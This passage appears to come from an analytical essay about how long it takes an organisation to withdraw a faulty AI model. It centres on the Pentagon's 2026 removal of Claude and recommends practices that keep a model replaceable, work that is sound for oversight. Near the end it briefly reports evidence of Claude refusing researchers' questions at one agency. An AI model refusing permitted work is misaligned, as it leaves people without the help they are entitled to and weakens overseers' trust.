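Staff also adapt to the model they use. Each model makes different mistakes, and people who have used one for months know which of its answers to check. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, worries that just after a switch, people will keep checking for the old model's mistakes while the new one makes different ones. Newer staff may never have decided a refund without a model, so the retailer can't simply go back to manual work.

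Other obstacles involve permission. A bank, hospital or army may have to review each model's security before the model handles sensitive data, and the approval covers only that model. The retailer's suppliers may also run the refund model inside their own products, under contracts the retailer has never seen. If nobody has approved a second model, the retailer has no replacement to switch to.

Many of these tasks have to happen in order. Suppose the retailer needs six weeks to find every use of the model, four to choose a replacement, eight to rebuild its software and twelve for a security review, for a total of 30 weeks. If the developer switched the model off on the first day, none of these tasks would get shorter, and the retailer would have no automated refunds for all 30 weeks. Having a second model already approved would cut the removal time to 14 weeks, and also keeping a current list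 of uses would cut it to eight. Hiring more engineers might speed up the rebuilding but would do little to shorten the review.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

By February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model (one of the most capable available) on the Pentagon's classified networks. *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic's AI tools* (Defense One, 2026) cites a defence official who said Claude had been the easiest to run on Amazon's cloud, which supplies the largest share of the military's cloud capacity. Analysts used it mainly to sort and summarise intelligence. It also ran inside Maven, a system run by the software company Palantir that the military uses to organise intelligence and identify targets. Kahn described Claude as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an independent agent, and said it had no connection to weapons.

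Claude was removed because of a dispute over terms of use. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, traced his alarm to January, when Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in a raid on Venezuela. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael realised the military might be dependent on one supplier "without another alternative".

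On 27 February, the day before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, President Trump told most federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately. He gave the Pentagon six months because the technology was already part of military platforms, according to PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred military contractors from using its products in defence work.

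People who knew the systems expected removing Claude to take a long time. Defense One's sources had predicted that the military would need three months or more to regain access to such a powerful tool on classified networks, and perhaps twelve or more to replace the capability. In *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026), a Reuters report of 19 March carried by Air Force Times, Joe Saunders, who runs the contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, while another contractor said only that it could take months. Reuters also found that some staff had gone back to tools such as Microsoft Excel for work they had given to Claude, including searches of large datasets. On 17 March, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) had reported that the department would need more than a month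 just to begin moving off the tools it was using in Iran.

The deadline moved twice, as memos obtained for Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) show.

| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Hegseth sets a six-month limit, ending on 27 August |
| 6 March | 7 | The department's chief information officer gives 180 days, to 2 September |
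| 2 April | 34 | A nearly identical memo starts the 180 days again, to 29 September |
| 21 May | 83 | The Air Force issues its own order |
| 9 July | 132 | The Air Force's research laboratory formally notifies its contractors |
| 10 September | 195 | Michael says about 90% of the work has moved |
| 5 October | 220 | The department says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

Reports about the final weeks conflict. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reports that Michael said on 10 September that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". The BBC's 5 October report, republished by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, cites several people who said the department had still been using Claude the week before, including in operations against Iran, and who described it as embedded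 in Maven. Kahn told the BBC that models were "not just plug and play" and that deep integration would have made Claude hard to remove quickly.

Outsiders can't easily check either account, and the department's statement may not cover every use. In June the National Security Agency was using Anthropic's Mythos, for which a presidential memo allowed an exception, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* (2026). Asked on television on 20 November whether the Pentagon used Claude, Michael said it did not do so for "war activities" or "supply chain activities", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

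Civilian agencies moved much faster. The State Department told staff with customised versions of Claude to move to another approved model by 6 March, a week after the order, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026). The Treasury said it was ending all use of Claude, and the health department directed staff to ChatGPT and Gemini, as Reuters reported in The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026). An investor in defence start-ups said ten of his firms had also already stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*.

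Replacing a model quickly can mean accepting a worse one. TechRadar's *Anthropic's Claude models are no longer available* reports that the State Department's chatbot went from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to the older GPT-4.1, which had no information after May 2024. A defence official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. Those systems had other limits, such as no way to build agents, so the difference in models explains only part of the gap. These individual cases don't show how much work the government lost overall.

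### What slowed the Pentagon down

Some of the delay was technical. Engineers had built parts of Maven's prompts and workflows with Anthropic's coding tool, so Palantir had to rebuild some of the software as well as change the model. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. Security approval was slower, and Kahn said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months.

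Contractors also had trouble finding where their software used Claude. Software companies build on one another's products, so the final user may not know which products call an Anthropic model. In *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026), government contracts lawyer Franklin Turner said contractors might struggle to show that their software included no open-source code from Anthropic. In February, the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used the company's tools.

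Much of the rest was administrative. Each layer of the military wrote its own order before the next one acted. The Air Force's order was less than a page long, but it came 49 days after the second departmental memo. By the time the research laboratory sent its formal notice to contractors, 132 of the original 181 days had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier.

Some users were also reluctant to remove Claude. A Pentagon technologist told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to build automated workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, expecting Anthropic and the government to settle. Contractors considered removing Claude in a way that would let them restore it quickly.

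The lawsuits gave offices a reason to wait, since an office that removed Claude promptly might have had to restore it. On 27 August, the original deadline, a federal judge in California ruled against the government's broader restrictions. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude, according to MeriTalk. Ten days later, the department announced the end of its use of Claude.

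The war was another reason to keep Claude, since staff were using it to analyse intelligence about Iran. The 6 March memo allowed exemptions for critical work that had no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The chief information officer had to approve each exemption personally, after the unit submitted a plan for managing the risk.

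The BBC could not establish why the department missed its August date, and no public account divides the 220 days among these causes. The State Department switched in a week, which gives a rough idea of how long a simple change of model takes. It had the same order and supplier, but its chatbot needed no approval for classified networks and wasn't supporting a war. The State Department probably also relied on Claude less, so the comparison is imperfect.

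If Claude had had a dangerous alignment mistake that somebody recognised on the day of the order, U would have been 220 days. In the earlier worked example, a delay that long left about an even chance of correction if the harm built slowly and almost none if it built quickly. The 220-day figure is probably too pessimistic for an obvious fault, because staff delayed when they thought Claude worked well, and proof that it was corrupting their intelligence would have made them act faster. The Pentagon's pace is a better guide for a fault that users like or don't believe in.

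### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

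U is short at release, before anyone has had time to notice a fault, and it grows until someone does. Suppose a developer could remove a new model in one day, but each month of use adds ten days to the job. If somebody notices a fault after 30 days, removal takes another 11, for a total of 41. If somebody notices it after a year, removal takes about another 123, for a total of 488. With H averaging a year, the chance of correction falls from 89% to 26%. Most of that fall comes from noticing late, since the chance after a year would be only 37% even if removal still took one day. But dependence makes noticing late worse, because each day of delay adds a day and a third to the total.

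The dilemma is a tendency, and developers can weaken it by finding faults earlier and by making late changes easier. A staged rollout reveals some faults while few people depend on the model. A hosted model is also much easier to change late than a railway or a power station, since sometimes a customer only has to change the line of code that names the model.

Competition also helps keep a model removable. OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon's classified networks within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, the department had agreed by 1 May to use products from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in classified systems. Michael said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than both, though he had ordered the change and so had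 a strong interest in praising it. The removal took much less time than the 12 to 18 months that Saunders had predicted.

These are good arguments against treating any single model as permanent, but they don't help much with a fault that competing models share. If every available model flatters its users, changing suppliers won't remove the flattery. The Pentagon also didn't reduce its reliance on AI, and it ended the year with more AI suppliers.

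### Whether reliance on AI weakens people's ability to change course

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) warns about reliance on AI as a whole. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. People can also steer these institutions directly, by voting, buying, striking or leaving. The paper argues that as AI takes over more of the work, institutions need people less and people become less able to steer them.

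This can happen without any AI seeking power, because each firm or government that replaces people with AI may just be trying to keep up with competitors that already have. The effects can reinforce one another. A company that earns more from AI can spend more on influencing the law, and a state that raises less of its revenue from workers has less reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues think people's loss of influence could become permanent, because those who wanted to reverse it would no longer have the means.

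Critics can point out that people still own the companies and elect the governments. If AI systems reliably follow their users' instructions, a citizen could use one to understand a policy, organise opposition or check what officials are doing. People also rely completely on electricity without losing control of their governments. The usual reply is that electricity doesn't make decisions, while institutions increasingly use AI to decide what officials see and how they respond. The argument is theoretical, and nobody yet knows how fast such a change would happen or whether laws could stop it.

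The Pentagon case supports the critics in one respect. Political leaders ordered the department to stop using a tool that many of its users thought was the best available, and it eventually complied, even though a war began the day after the order. But the leaders were only choosing between AI suppliers. Retired admiral Mark Montgomery told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing work that used to take days of analysis. If the department returned this work to people, it would have to accept fewer targets or hire many more analysts. It could still do so, but the choice becomes harder as rival armies speed up.

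### Practices that keep a model replaceable

To change course, an organisation needs both a workable alternative and somebody with the authority to act on evidence. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026), a review of 72 works on technological dependence, illustrates this with two hypothetical hospitals. One has a committee that can suspend an AI system, but no safe way to run the service without it. The other could switch systems easily, but nobody there has a duty to consider complaints.

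The Pentagon was like the hospital with the committee. The president had given the order, and there was no approved substitute. A company whose staff enjoy a flattering model is more likely to resemble the other hospital. Tran also warns that a change of supplier doesn't prove an institution has learned anything, because a price rise or a commercial dispute may have caused it. The Pentagon changed suppliers because of contract terms, so its eventual success is weak evidence that it would act on signs of a fault.

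Tran regards a completed trial migration, a funded continuity plan and staff who keep the necessary skills as good evidence that an organisation can leave a system. A list of other suppliers or a contractual right to cancel is weaker evidence. To have a tested substitute, the organisation should run its real prompts on a second model, obtain the security approvals and send it some live work. This means paying for two contracts and doing much of the testing twice.

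A second model also protects less than it seems to, because the same fault can affect both models. Suppose each of two models has a 10% chance of needing withdrawal in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both is 1%. If half of each model's risk comes from causes that affect both, the chance of losing both is about 5%. An organisation should therefore test the substitute for the same faults and prefer one from a different developer, with different training data.

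The Pentagon began to diversify its AI models after the dispute. Michael said relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the merits of the dispute. An Oracle executive said defence officials were asking cloud companies to make their services work together so that the department could switch between models (Defense One, 2026). In a June memo, President Trump told national security agencies to work with more than one provider (The Star, *Trump signs AI memo addressing issues in Anthropic-Pentagon feud*, 2026).

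An organisation can run a removal drill by switching a model off for an afternoon, without warning most staff, and seeing what stops. This would reveal hidden uses faster than asking every contractor to fill in a form. The organisation loses an afternoon's output, and a mistake during the drill could harm a real customer, so the first drills should involve work that can wait. The organisation should also time each drill. A company that needs three days to restore its service has learned something about U that it couldn't have learned from its contract.

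**Manual procedures.** Staff can keep deciding a share of the cases themselves. If the refund company's staff decided 2,000 of its 40,000 weekly refunds at five minutes each, the work would take about 167 hours a week, or roughly four people. If they decided cases the model had already approved, without seeing its reasons, they would find about 30 improper refunds in the first week. This would keep them in practice and cut D from six weeks to one. But deciding every refund would take 83 people, so in an emergency these four could handle only the most urgent twentieth, and the company would have to decide beforehand which customers could wait.

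**Limits on one model's share.** A bank might rule that no model may handle more than half of its fraud checks, or that no model may take over a task until a second one has passed the same tests. Either rule limits how much work stops when the bank withdraws a model. However, some work then goes to a weaker model, and staff have to look for faults in both. Using the same limit for every task may also be too crude, because stopping half of a bank's marketing emails would do less harm than stopping a tenth of its payments. The limit should depend on how much harm a sudden stop would do.

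**Authority to act on evidence.** Tran asks for a place to record a challenge, a named person or body that must answer it, reasons that others can review, and the practical power to carry out the decision. Each case takes staff time, and some challenges will be wrong. The responsible body may decide to keep the model, which Tran accepts if the body records its reasons and safeguards and can revisit the decision. The June 2026 alert about OpenAI's agents reached staff who judged that the test could continue, and nobody with more authority was required to review that judgement.

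Few people have tested these practices on AI systems. In a review, Tran develops concepts from other research and finds that published national indicators mostly don't measure correction or workable exits. The Pentagon's migration comes closest to a large test of substitution, but nobody designed it to measure anything. An organisation could learn more by running the same drill every six months and publishing how long recovery took.

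Customers and developers may also want opposite things from contracts. Michael feared that Claude might stop working during a mission. The appeals court found that concern reasonable, citing evidence that Claude had refused researchers' questions at one agency and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). June's presidential memo responds to the same fear by calling for contractual guarantees that no supplier can disable or alter an AI system in use without federal approval, according to a summary by Carahsoft, a government technology reseller.

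This protects soldiers from losing a tool during an operation, but a developer that found an alignment mistake would need permission to correct the model. The time an official took to agree would become part of U. The two sides could shorten that time by always having an official on duty to approve emergency changes. They could also agree in advance on corrections the developer may make without asking, such as returning to a version the agency has already tested. An agency with a second model ready would have less reason to refuse, because it could keep working for a day without the first.
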